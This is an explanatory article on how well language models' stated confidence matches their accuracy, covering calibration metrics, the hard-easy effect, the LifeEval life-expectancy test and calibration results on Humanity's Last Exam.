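# Language model calibration on questions too hard to verify

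## What does it mean for a model to be calibrated, and what makes a question hard?

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that replies to written questions in writing. Together with an answer it can give a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that the answer is right. The model is calibrated when these numbers agree with how often it is right: of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8, about 80% are correct, and of those it gives with confidence 0.6, about 60%. With $p$ for the confidence and $y$ for the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), perfect calibration means that, for every value of $p$ the model uses,

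$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p) = p.$$

A model can be calibrated without being very accurate. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) give the example of a model that is right 70% of the time and always gives confidence 0.7, which makes it perfectly calibrated. They call calibration a "population-level property", and a single answer can't show whether a model has it. An answer given with confidence 0.8 that turns out wrong may be one of the 20% that a calibrated model gets wrong at that confidence. As Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024) note in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, a test needs many answers at the same level of confidence, each with a label recording whether it is right or wrong.

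People want to know a model's confidence so they can decide whether to rely on an answer, look it up, or ask somebody else. This is most useful to someone who can't look the answer up. But we can only check whether a model's confidence is reliable by using labels, which come from people who could tell whether the answers were correct.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest method is to ask. The prompt requests a probability and the model writes one out; this is its *stated confidence*, which many papers call verbalized confidence. Another method uses probabilities that the model computes anyway. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $a$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$ is the product

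$$p(a \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid x, a_{<t}).$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low scores regardless of their quality, so researchers often take the $T$-th root of the product, where $T$ is the number of tokens, before comparing answers of different lengths. They can also ask the model the same question many times and use the share of samples that agree on an answer as a measure of confidence.

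These methods can give different numbers for the same answer. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities in three models and found stated confidence only slightly better calibrated. Token probabilities tended to be higher. They note that the comparison is flawed because the models reasoned in writing before they answered. Once the text contains "the answer should be C", the token C is very likely to follow, however poor the reasoning. Stated confidence is coarse. On one of the tests in the same study, 91% of the confidence values from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%. Still, most users have to rely on stated confidence because they see only the text in a chat window.

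The moment at which the model gives its confidence matters too. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, distinguish a confidence given before any work on the question from one given after the model has written out its reasoning $z$ and its answer $a$:

$$p_{\text{before}} = \Pr(y=1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = \Pr(y=1 \mid x, z, a).$$

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in six attempts out of ten. Before each attempt, the correct confidence is 0.6, and we should check it against the success rate over many attempts. After an attempt, we can examine the model's reasoning, which may contain a visible mistake, and we should check the confidence against whether that one answer is right. A good confidence would now be higher for the six successes than for the four failures. If it stays at 0.6 for all ten, it is still calibrated over the ten attempts, but it doesn't help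 us distinguish successes from failures.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is *overconfidence*, the mean confidence over a set of questions minus the accuracy. A negative value means underconfidence. The eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested averaged 88% confidence and answered 79% of questions correctly, so they were overconfident by 9 points.

Averages hide errors that cancel. A model may be too sure when it gives 0.95 and not sure enough when it gives 0.6. To catch this, researchers sort the $n$ answers by confidence into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ and compare, within each bin, the share of right answers $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ with the mean confidence $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

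$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The *root-mean-square calibration error* squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root at the end:

$$\mathrm{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

Root-mean-square calibration error squares the gaps, which gives large ones more weight. If 90 answers out of 100 are in a bin with no gap and ten are in a bin with a gap of 0.5, the expected calibration error is 0.05 and the root-mean-square error is about 0.16. On the same bins, the root-mean-square error is never smaller than the expected calibration error, so comparing a value of one with a value of the other reveals little. Both measures are in use. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, reports the root-mean-square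 error, following Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level benchmark.

Researchers choose the bins, and different bins give different errors for the same answers. Michael and colleagues used ten bins of equal width plus one for a confidence of exactly 1, while *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, used bins of 100 predictions each. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify their choice. Neither formula shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so overconfidence should be reported alongside them.

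The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome,

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

and lower is better. A right answer at confidence 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. The expected score is lowest when the confidence equals the true probability of being right, so neither exaggeration nor false modesty pays. But the Brier score mixes two things. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, give the standard decomposition, in which $q(p)$ is the true share of right answers among those with confidence $p$:

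$$\mathrm{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(q(p) - p)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[q(p)\,(1 - q(p))\bigr].$$

The squared gap on the left is the calibration error. The other term is the variation in correctness among answers with the same confidence, and it shrinks as confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. A model can therefore have a lower Brier score than another model and still be worse calibrated.

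*Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding 0.2 to all of them would leave it unchanged but could ruin the calibration.

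### One confidence, two sets of questions

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, each with confidence 0.90. It gets 98 of the easy questions right and 82 of the hard ones.

| Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 0.90 | 0.98 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.026 |
| 100 hard | 0.90 | 0.82 | +0.08 | 0.08 | 0.154 |
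| All 200 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |

Over all 200 questions the model is perfectly calibrated, but it is overconfident by 8 points on the hard half and underconfident by 8 points on the easy half, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The zero in the bottom row depends on having equal numbers of hard and easy questions. With 150 hard questions and 50 easy ones, accuracy falls to 0.86 and the same model, giving the same confidence, is overconfident by 4 points. Calibration is a relation between a model's confidence and a particular set of questions, so it makes little sense to call a model calibrated without naming the questions.

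Manggala and colleagues give a similar case, in which a model has confidence 0.8 in every answer but is right 65% of the time on one group and 95% on another. They argue that the average is of little use to someone who cares about only one of the groups. Detommaso and colleagues imagine a model that is overconfident about its academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states, and note that such a model can still be perfectly calibrated overall. Both papers propose the same kind of remedy, which is to require that confidence match accuracy within each of many groups of questions. This stricter standard is better, but it needs labels for every group.

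In this example, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.90 is always stating its overall accuracy. Its expected calibration error and root-mean-square calibration error are both zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the 180 right answers and the 20 wrong ones all have the same confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn of this case in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, and Finlay and colleagues report AUROC and the Brier score alongside calibration error for the same reason.

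AUROC can also be misleadingly high. If the model gives 0.98 to every easy question and 0.82 to every hard one, the calibration errors in both halves vanish and AUROC rises to 0.72, even though the scores only sort questions by difficulty. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates a score that depends on the difficulty of each question and ignores the answer. Its expected calibration error was perfect and its AUROC was 0.83. A high AUROC on a mix of easy and hard questions may therefore reflect only an ability to tell which questions are hard.

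### How hard a question is to answer

So far, "hard" has meant that the model often gets the question wrong. This *answering difficulty* depends on the model, and the most direct estimate of it is that model's failure rate over repeated attempts. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses the expected success rate instead. Ideally, a model's confidence before an attempt would equal one minus the answering difficulty.

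Researchers often use human yardsticks instead. They take the school grade at which a question is set, the ratings of experts, or the number of steps in the solution. These are easy to come by, but they describe what people find hard. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, starts from graded answers and estimates two things together, the difficulty $\beta_i$ of each question and the ability $\theta_j$ of each test-taker. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance that test-taker $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

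$$\Pr(y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}.$$

When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and one unit more of ability raises it to about 73%.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) fitted this formula to the graded answers of more than 4,300 language models, as the test-takers, on each of six question sets. Newer models left out of the fit also did worse as the estimated difficulty rose, so the scale measures something general about models. It matches human measures of difficulty poorly. The strongest rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was 0.56, between difficulty and answer length in one set of mathematics problems, while the correlation with the number of reasoning steps in the same set was −0.08. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.34 between human ratings and item-response difficulty,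 based on 35 models and 2,000 mathematics questions. A study that sorts questions by school grade and one that sorts them by failure rate can therefore reach different conclusions about calibration on "hard" questions and both be right.

Michael and colleagues measure difficulty without raters or failure rates by using questions with known odds, such as how long a person of a given age and sex will live. They define difficulty as one minus the best score that any answer could achieve. This definition is clean, but few questions have known odds. For most, failure rates and item response theory are the best measures available, and both require someone to grade the answers.

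### How hard an answer is to check

*Verification difficulty* is how hard it is for humans, with whatever tools they have, to tell whether an answer is right. It can be low when answering difficulty is high. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he obtained with an AI model, is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs. Cutts (2026) estimates in *AI is turning math into a science* that just reading it would take a person more than 13 working years, but a fairly simple program, the kernel, can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within about a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). People still had to check that the code stated the hypothesis correctly, and for that they relied on a formal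 statement that experts had already vetted.

The opposite case is a judgment that is easy to give and hard to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei gives the example of advice to eat only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to state but would take years to test on a population. A model that called this bad advice would probably be right, so the question is easy to answer, but proving the answer would require that test. A question can also be easy on both counts, such as what the capital of a US state is, or hard on both, such as whether a large program is free of security flaws. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) notes that a rigorous check for such flaws may require a full audit or a formal proof.

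On many tasks, checking an answer is easier than finding one. The same paper tested one model on questions that require long web searches, and the model needed about 75 tool calls to find a candidate answer and 18 to verify one. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own solutions to advanced mathematics problems. Except on a few problems, the share of steps they judged correctly was higher than the share they had written correctly. This is evidence of some skill at checking, because a model that approved every step would have made the two shares equal. But human annotators supplied the labels, so the result covers only mathematics that people could grade.

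Making a benchmark's questions harder to answer does not by itself make them harder to mark. Wei observes that a competition problem is trivial to check for anyone who has the answer key. An exam can be so hard that every model fails it and still be easy to mark, because somebody established the answers beforehand.

The *verification limit* is the point past which humans cannot reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, even with their tools. It moves as the tools improve. Without a proof checker, for example, 17 million lines of argument would lie well beyond it. Past the limit, we can still average a model's confidences, but we cannot compute any of the formulas above, because each also requires $y$, which is unknown, or the accuracy computed from it. Failure rates and item response theory also depend on graded answers, so it becomes hard to tell even how difficult the questions are for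 the model.

Suppose that nobody could mark the hard half of the 200 questions in the example. People would see only that the model gives 0.90 and is right 98% of the time, and they could reasonably conclude that its confidence is, if anything, too low. On the unmarked half the model would be wrong 18% of the time, nearly twice as often as its confidence implies, but there would be no sign of this in the marked half. Using the marked half to judge the unmarked half requires an assumption about how the two are related. The question is what evidence could justify such an assumption, and when, if ever, a model's record on answers that people can check gives them good reason to believe its confidence in answers that they cannot.

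## Does overconfidence grow as questions get harder?

Psychologists asked this question about people long before language models existed. In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff studied general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population. In such tests, people pick an answer and state their confidence, from 0.5 for a guess to 1 for certainty. As *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) summarizes the result, people were overconfident on questions they got right less than about 75% of the time, and underconfident on easier ones.

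Juslin and colleagues argue that much of the hard-easy effect comes from how overconfidence is calculated. Bad luck on a test lowers measured accuracy and raises measured overconfidence by the same amount. Someone who is truly right 75% of the time, and always 75% confident, will look overconfident if they happen to score 70% and underconfident if they score 80%. The limits of the scale also contribute, because nobody with a perfect score can be overconfident. When they reviewed studies that used two-answer questions and corrected for both problems, the effect almost disappeared. A convincing test on language models therefore needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the model's own score, or at least differences too large to be luck.

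### Eleven models, six sets of questions

The most direct test comes from Michael and colleagues, who registered their plan of analysis before they began. Their eleven models date from 2024 and 2025. The overall result, 88% confidence against 79% accuracy, hides large differences between the six question sets:

- BoolQ has true-or-false trivia questions.
- SciQ has multiple-choice science questions.
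- SAT-EN has reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam.
- LSAT-AR has logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, such as scheduling six students' talks under a list of constraints.
- HaluEval supplies an answer, and the model states how likely it is to be right. About half of the answers are deliberately false.
- LifeEval asks how long people will live.

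The table averages the results for the eleven models, with the differences taken before rounding.

| Question set | Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | 86 | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| HaluEval | 1,790 | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| BoolQ | 2,503 | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LifeEval | 751 | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| SciQ | 995 | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | 173 | 82% | 94% | −12 |

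The overall gap depends on how these sets are weighted. With equal weights, confidence is 80% and accuracy 73%.

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four, as the hard-easy effect predicts, but the pattern did not follow difficulty exactly. SciQ was slightly easier than SAT-EN but produced less underconfidence. HaluEval's accuracy is a poor measure of difficulty because it is just the share of supplied answers that were true, which is 52% for every model. The sets also differ in subject and format, and the researchers compared them by difficulty only after the fact.

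On the logic puzzles, overconfidence depended on how hard the puzzles were for the particular model. DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3 and two Gemini 2.5 models got 95% to 97% of them right, with a mean confidence of 94%, so they were slightly underconfident. The other seven models got 37% right on average, with a mean confidence of 78%, so they were overconfident by 41 points. All the models answered the same questions, so subject and format can't explain the difference. With only 86 puzzles, luck could shift a model's accuracy by perhaps ten points, which is far too little to explain it.

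*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The weaker models overestimated their performance, while the stronger ones were closer to calibrated or even underconfident.

### Guessing an age at death

To vary difficulty and nothing else, Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, which asks many versions of a single question.

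1. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. One example is an American man who has lived at least 25 years.
2. The model guesses the age at which he will die, say 78.
3. The model states the probability that this guess is within a certain number of years of the truth. The number, called the radius, is 1, 5, 10 or 20.
4. The researchers calculate the true probability from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration, which list the chance of dying at each age.

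Let $q_i(s)$ be the chance that a person of sex $s$ who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. For someone who has already reached age $a$, the chance that a guess $g$ is within $r$ years of the truth is

$$P(g, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s), \qquad S_i(a,s) = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1} \bigl(1 - q_j(s)\bigr).$$

Here $S_i(a,s)$ is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$, so each term of the sum is the chance of reaching a particular age and dying at that age. If the sum is 0.30 and the model's confidence is 0.35, the model is overconfident by 5 percentage points on that question. The difficulty of a question is one minus the highest possible $P$. A radius of one year makes a question very hard, and a radius of twenty years makes it easy.

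This addresses most of Juslin and colleagues' concerns. The life tables determine difficulty, regardless of what the model answers. The score is an exact probability, so luck doesn't affect it. (The researchers originally planned to mark each guess as right or wrong, and they report the change.) The ends of the scale remain a problem, because when the true chance is 10%, a stated confidence can be 90 points too high but only 10 points too low.

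The models were overconfident by about 25 points on the hardest questions and underconfident by about 12 on the easiest. On the hardest, which had a radius of one year, they stated an average confidence of 34.2%, and the true chance was 9.6%. On the easiest, which had a radius of twenty years, they stated 80.5%, and the true chance was 92.0%. Between the two radii, their confidence rose by 46 points, while the true chance rose by 82.

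Michael and colleagues then fitted a line for each model to show how overconfidence changes with difficulty. The slope is 0 if confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and near 1 if confidence hardly responds to difficulty. It averaged 0.168 for the five models sold as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and 0.732 for the six chat models. When a question becomes 10 points harder, overconfidence grows on average by about 2 points in the reasoning models and 7 in the chat models.

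| Model | Type | Mean confidence | Mean true chance | Slope | Answers with strong signs of life-table data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 57% | 54% | 0.053 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 53% | 54% | 0.092 | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | reasoning | 53% | 54% | 0.180 | 0% |
| o3 | reasoning | 54% | 54% | 0.189 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | chat | 64% | 54% | 0.192 | 35% |
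| Claude Sonnet 4 | reasoning | 50% | 54% | 0.327 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | chat | 60% | 55% | 0.604 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 64% | 53% | 0.782 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | chat | 72% | 54% | 0.874 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | chat | 60% | 48% | 0.941 | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | chat | 80% | 53% | 0.996 | 0% |

Ten of the eleven models guessed almost equally well. Their guesses had mean true chances of being right between 53% and 55%, close to the 57% that perfect guesses would have had, so the large differences in calibration came almost entirely from how confident the models were. Claude Haiku 3 was about as sure of a one-year radius as of a twenty-year one, while DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its confidence almost fully for the size of the radius.

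Some models may have done well because they had memorized the tables. Michael and colleagues used another language model to look for signs of memorization in the written reasoning, and the last column gives the share of answers with strong signs. The two models with the lowest slopes have the highest shares. When the researchers kept only answers with no such signs, the average slopes hardly changed (0.197 for reasoning models and 0.728 for chat models). But DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each had fewer than 50 answers left, and o3's slope rose to 0.412. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is better evidence because it had 692 answers left, with a slope of 0.177.

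It's less clear that reasoning itself is the cause. The reasoning models are also mostly newer, and the chat group includes a small model with 8 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, has a lower slope than Claude Sonnet 4.

LifeEval is also unusual because the radius given in each question shows how hard the question is, whereas a difficult mathematics problem may look routine. The type of uncertainty differs too. Nobody can know when a particular man will die, so a model can learn nothing more once it has learned the life tables. A mathematics problem has a definite answer, and a model gets it wrong because it makes a mistake or lacks the necessary knowledge. LifeEval shows that many models adjust too little even when the difficulty is visible, but it doesn't test how well the models with low slopes would detect hidden difficulty.

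### Exams and expert questions

School and university questions are closer to ordinary use. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over the three subjects, fell from 82% to 74% to 49% as the level rose. Its expected calibration error rose from 12 points to 20 to 37, mostly because of overconfidence. Between high-school and expert level, calibration error also rose from 17 points to 43 for Llama 3 70B and from 25 to 49 for Claude 3 Sonnet.

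GPT-4o's accuracy predicted its calibration error better than the school level of the questions did. It got 96% of the college biology questions right, with a calibration error of 4 points. On high-school physics, it got 72% right, with an error of 21 points.

How the researchers asked for confidence made a large difference. In one version of the test, the model estimated how many of ten questions it would get right and answered the questions separately. This reduced GPT-4o's average error on the expert questions from 37 points to 16. But it raised Claude 3 Sonnet's error on college biology, where the model was already well calibrated, from 4 points to 17. Some of the overconfidence on hard questions therefore comes from the method of asking, but a method that lowers confidence can make calibration worse where a model is usually right.

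Results from Brazilian entrance exams seem to be evidence against overconfidence growing with difficulty. In *Alvorada-Bench*, Godoy (2025) gave twenty models 4,515 multiple-choice questions from five exams and concluded that the models' confidence was well calibrated. Answers with the lowest stated uncertainty were right more than 90% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as uncertainty rose. The exams varied in difficulty. Average accuracy was 86% on the national school-leaving exam and 61% on the entrance exam for a military engineering institute.

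But Godoy gives no overconfidence figures for the separate exams, and a steady fall in accuracy is evidence of discrimination more than calibration. The two hardest exams, both in engineering, make up only 19% of the questions. If the models were overconfident by 20 points on those two and underconfident by 5 on the other three, the overall gap would be close to zero. The study is good evidence that confidence helps predict whether an answer is right, but it doesn't contradict the hard-easy effect.

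A new benchmark could test the effect well but hasn't yet been used to do so. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built *ProbabilityBench* from simulated cases of peer review, secret communication between AI systems, and company default. As in LifeEval, the researchers know the exact probability of each outcome. They can make prediction harder by hiding facts from the model, and they defined three levels of difficulty for each type of case. However, they compared sixteen models only at the middle level, so the results show which models give better probabilities but can't be used to calculate a slope.

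### Can a model tell that a question is hard?

A model can lower its confidence on hard questions only if it can recognize that they are hard. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) examined this with sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems. Thirty-eight models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it, and answered it in separate sessions. The correlation between rating and accuracy was only −0.185. The models recognized the very hard problems but could barely rank the rest. Their accuracy was 67% in the quarter of cases they rated easiest, 68% in the next quarter, 59% in the third, and 38% in the quarter they rated hardest.

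Akimitsu also made the problems harder by inserting an irrelevant passage of about 37 words, which reduced accuracy by 12 points. The difficulty ratings should have risen, but they fell by 0.18 of a point, an only marginally significant change. Despite the paper's title, these ratings are not confidences, so they can't be used to calculate overconfidence. But the inserted passage, unlike anything in LifeEval, is a source of difficulty that the model may fail to notice, in which case it has no reason to lower its confidence.

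Models' behavior seems to contain more information about difficulty than these ratings do. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) defined a problem's difficulty as the share of other models that got it wrong. They rephrased each of 1,000 competition mathematics problems in seven ways and recorded how often a model's answer changed. The rank correlation between this frequency and difficulty was 0.56 on one set of problems and 0.53 on the other. It was still about 0.49 among problems the model had solved. For a measure based on token probabilities, the correlation was about 0.25. Answer changes give only partial information about difficulty, and the study doesn't measure overconfidence, but it suggests that a low-effort rating misses signs of difficulty that appear when a model attempts the problem several times.

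*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) studied several model families. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too, but the larger and more heavily trained models had no range of easy questions in which they made no errors or in which human supervisors could catch the errors. Early models often avoided questions, which was a crude way to signal doubt, while later ones much more often gave a sensible-looking wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar examples from o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of that year, though these are anecdotes. When a model nearly always answers, users have to rely on its stated confidence to tell when it is in doubt.

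### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated LifeEval on models from the second half of 2026. Studies with other aims have mixed results, even for a single model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that the same model's mean confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Older models in the portrait study were much less well calibrated. Llama 4 Maverick had a confidence of 88% but was right 58% of the time, little better than chance.

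To make its questions harder, the question-answering study buried the evidence that the model needed. Among answers with at least 90% confidence, GPT-5.6 Sol got 83% right with clean evidence and 81% with buried evidence. Because burying the evidence hardly affected the model, the comparison shows almost nothing about how its confidence responds to difficulty. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence, which is the direction the hard-easy effect predicts.

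The newer GPT-6 models can still be very overconfident. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) asked models to judge whether texts contained made-up or contradictory claims. GPT-6 Luna reported at least 90% confidence in 65% of its judgments, but only 77% of those were right. GPT-6 Sol reported that much confidence in 88% of all its judgments and in 69% of its wrong ones. Models built to return probabilities for decisions were less overconfident. Among these, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model explained 15%, but the datasets differ in more than difficulty.

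Two other 2026 studies found both underconfidence and overconfidence. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, a model diagnosed most types of case perfectly, but with only 75% to 85% confidence. On one type, where signs of Alzheimer's disease competed with signs of depression, it was right in four of nine trials with a mean confidence of 73%. Nine trials are too few to estimate the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested models after training meant to improve their calibration. They were underconfident on MATH-500, a fairly easy set of mathematics problems, and overconfident on the harder MinervaMath, where the expected calibration error was 23 points.

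There is therefore good evidence that overconfidence grows as questions get harder. The effect appears in logic puzzles, science exams, mathematics and life expectancy, and none of the apparent exceptions measured overconfidence separately on easy and hard questions. Its size varies too much to support a general correction. In models from 2024 and 2025, overconfidence of 25 to 55 points was common where accuracy fell below one half, but the best reasoning models showed little of the effect on LifeEval, and nobody has measured how much overconfidence grows with difficulty in the newest models. It can't be estimated from easy questions alone. GPT-4o was underconfident by 5 points on the science questions in Michael and colleagues' study and overconfident by 50 on the logic puzzles, so someone who had seen only its science results would have expected it to be underconfident on the puzzles too.

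## How well calibrated are models on expert-level questions?

Measuring overconfidence on hard questions directly requires hard questions with known answers. The best-known collection is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, with 41% in mathematics. Nearly 1,000 people wrote the questions, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports.

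### How the exam works

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the making of the exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in *Nature*.

1. A contributor submitted a question with a short, checkable answer and a written solution.
2. Several leading models tried the question. It went forward only if they failed or, for a multiple-choice question, if they did worse on average than random guessing.
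3. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped contributors improve the surviving questions, and organizers and experts picked the final set.
4. After the release, the organizers asked the public to report errors. They also removed questions that a simple web search could answer.

More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that defeated the models, and the 2,500 public questions come mostly from these.

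In the test, models are prompted for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, checks the answer against the key and extracts the confidence. If the response doesn't include one, o3-mini records 100%, so a missing confidence is scored as certainty.

The organizers report accuracy and root-mean-square calibration error, here in percentage points. They don't report AUROC or the Brier score.

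### Results since 2025

According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, every model had a calibration error above 80 and an accuracy below 10% when Scale first published results. By 24 November 2026, the top entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39, and the runner-up had an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20. The archived copy from that day doesn't include model names for these two entries. Several other entries match named models in the *Nature* paper or in a May 2026 table in Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*.

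The last column of the table below shows the calibration error each model would have if it gave every answer a confidence of 100%. This equals 100 minus the model's accuracy.

| Entry | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
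| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Runner-up, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Top entry, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

Much of the apparent progress in calibration comes from higher accuracy. Calibration error fell by 38 points from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It would have fallen by 44 points if both models had reported 100% confidence in every answer, only because the newer model gets more questions right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error is within 3 points of what it would be if the model always reported 100% confidence.

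The runner-up has nearly the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so the 31-point difference in their errors must come from their confidence. The runner-up's mean confidence can't be much more than 20 points from its accuracy, which puts that confidence at about 67% at most. The top entry's error, by contrast, is only 6 points below what it would be if the model were always certain.

Calibration has not improved steadily since early 2025 either. Of the 17 entries on the November HLE leaderboard that were more accurate than o3 and had a published calibration error, only the runner-up had a lower error than o3's 34. Researchers at Scale examined o3's result soon after the model's release in April 2025 and found it to be much weaker evidence of good calibration than its place among the best ever recorded on HLE would suggest.

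### Lower confidence without better judgment

*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares each model's calibration error with a baseline that keeps the model's answers but replaces its confidence in each one with a random number between 0 and 100. It also tests the models on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems that all four nearly always solve.

| Model | HLE accuracy | HLE confidence | HLE error | HLE error with random confidence | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K confidence |
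|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20% | 55% | 34 | 36 | 96.7% | 84% |
| o4-mini | 18% | 77% | 57 | 39 | 96.9% | 99% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13% | 96% | 80 | 42 | 96.2% | 100% |
| o1 | 8% | 93% | 83 | 45 | 96.4% | 100% |

(For three of the models, the HLE error is about 2 points smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. The standard formula doesn't allow this, so Scale's code must differ from it slightly, but not by enough to matter here.)

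Three of the models did far worse than random numbers. o3 did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its confidences were spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%, while o1's were nearly all high. Han and colleagues sorted o3's answers into ten bins by confidence and saw no clear relation between confidence and accuracy. They judged this from a chart and did not report an AUROC, so a weak relation is possible. But o3's error seems to be low mainly because its average confidence was lower, and its confidence seems to have separated right answers from wrong ones poorly or not at all.

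The error is easy to lower in this way. If o1 had subtracted 40 points from every confidence it gave, its mean confidence on HLE would have fallen from 93% to 53% and its error from 83 to roughly 45, but its AUROC would have stayed the same. If o3 had given 50% confidence for every answer, its error would have been about 30, lower than the 34 it achieved by varying its confidence.

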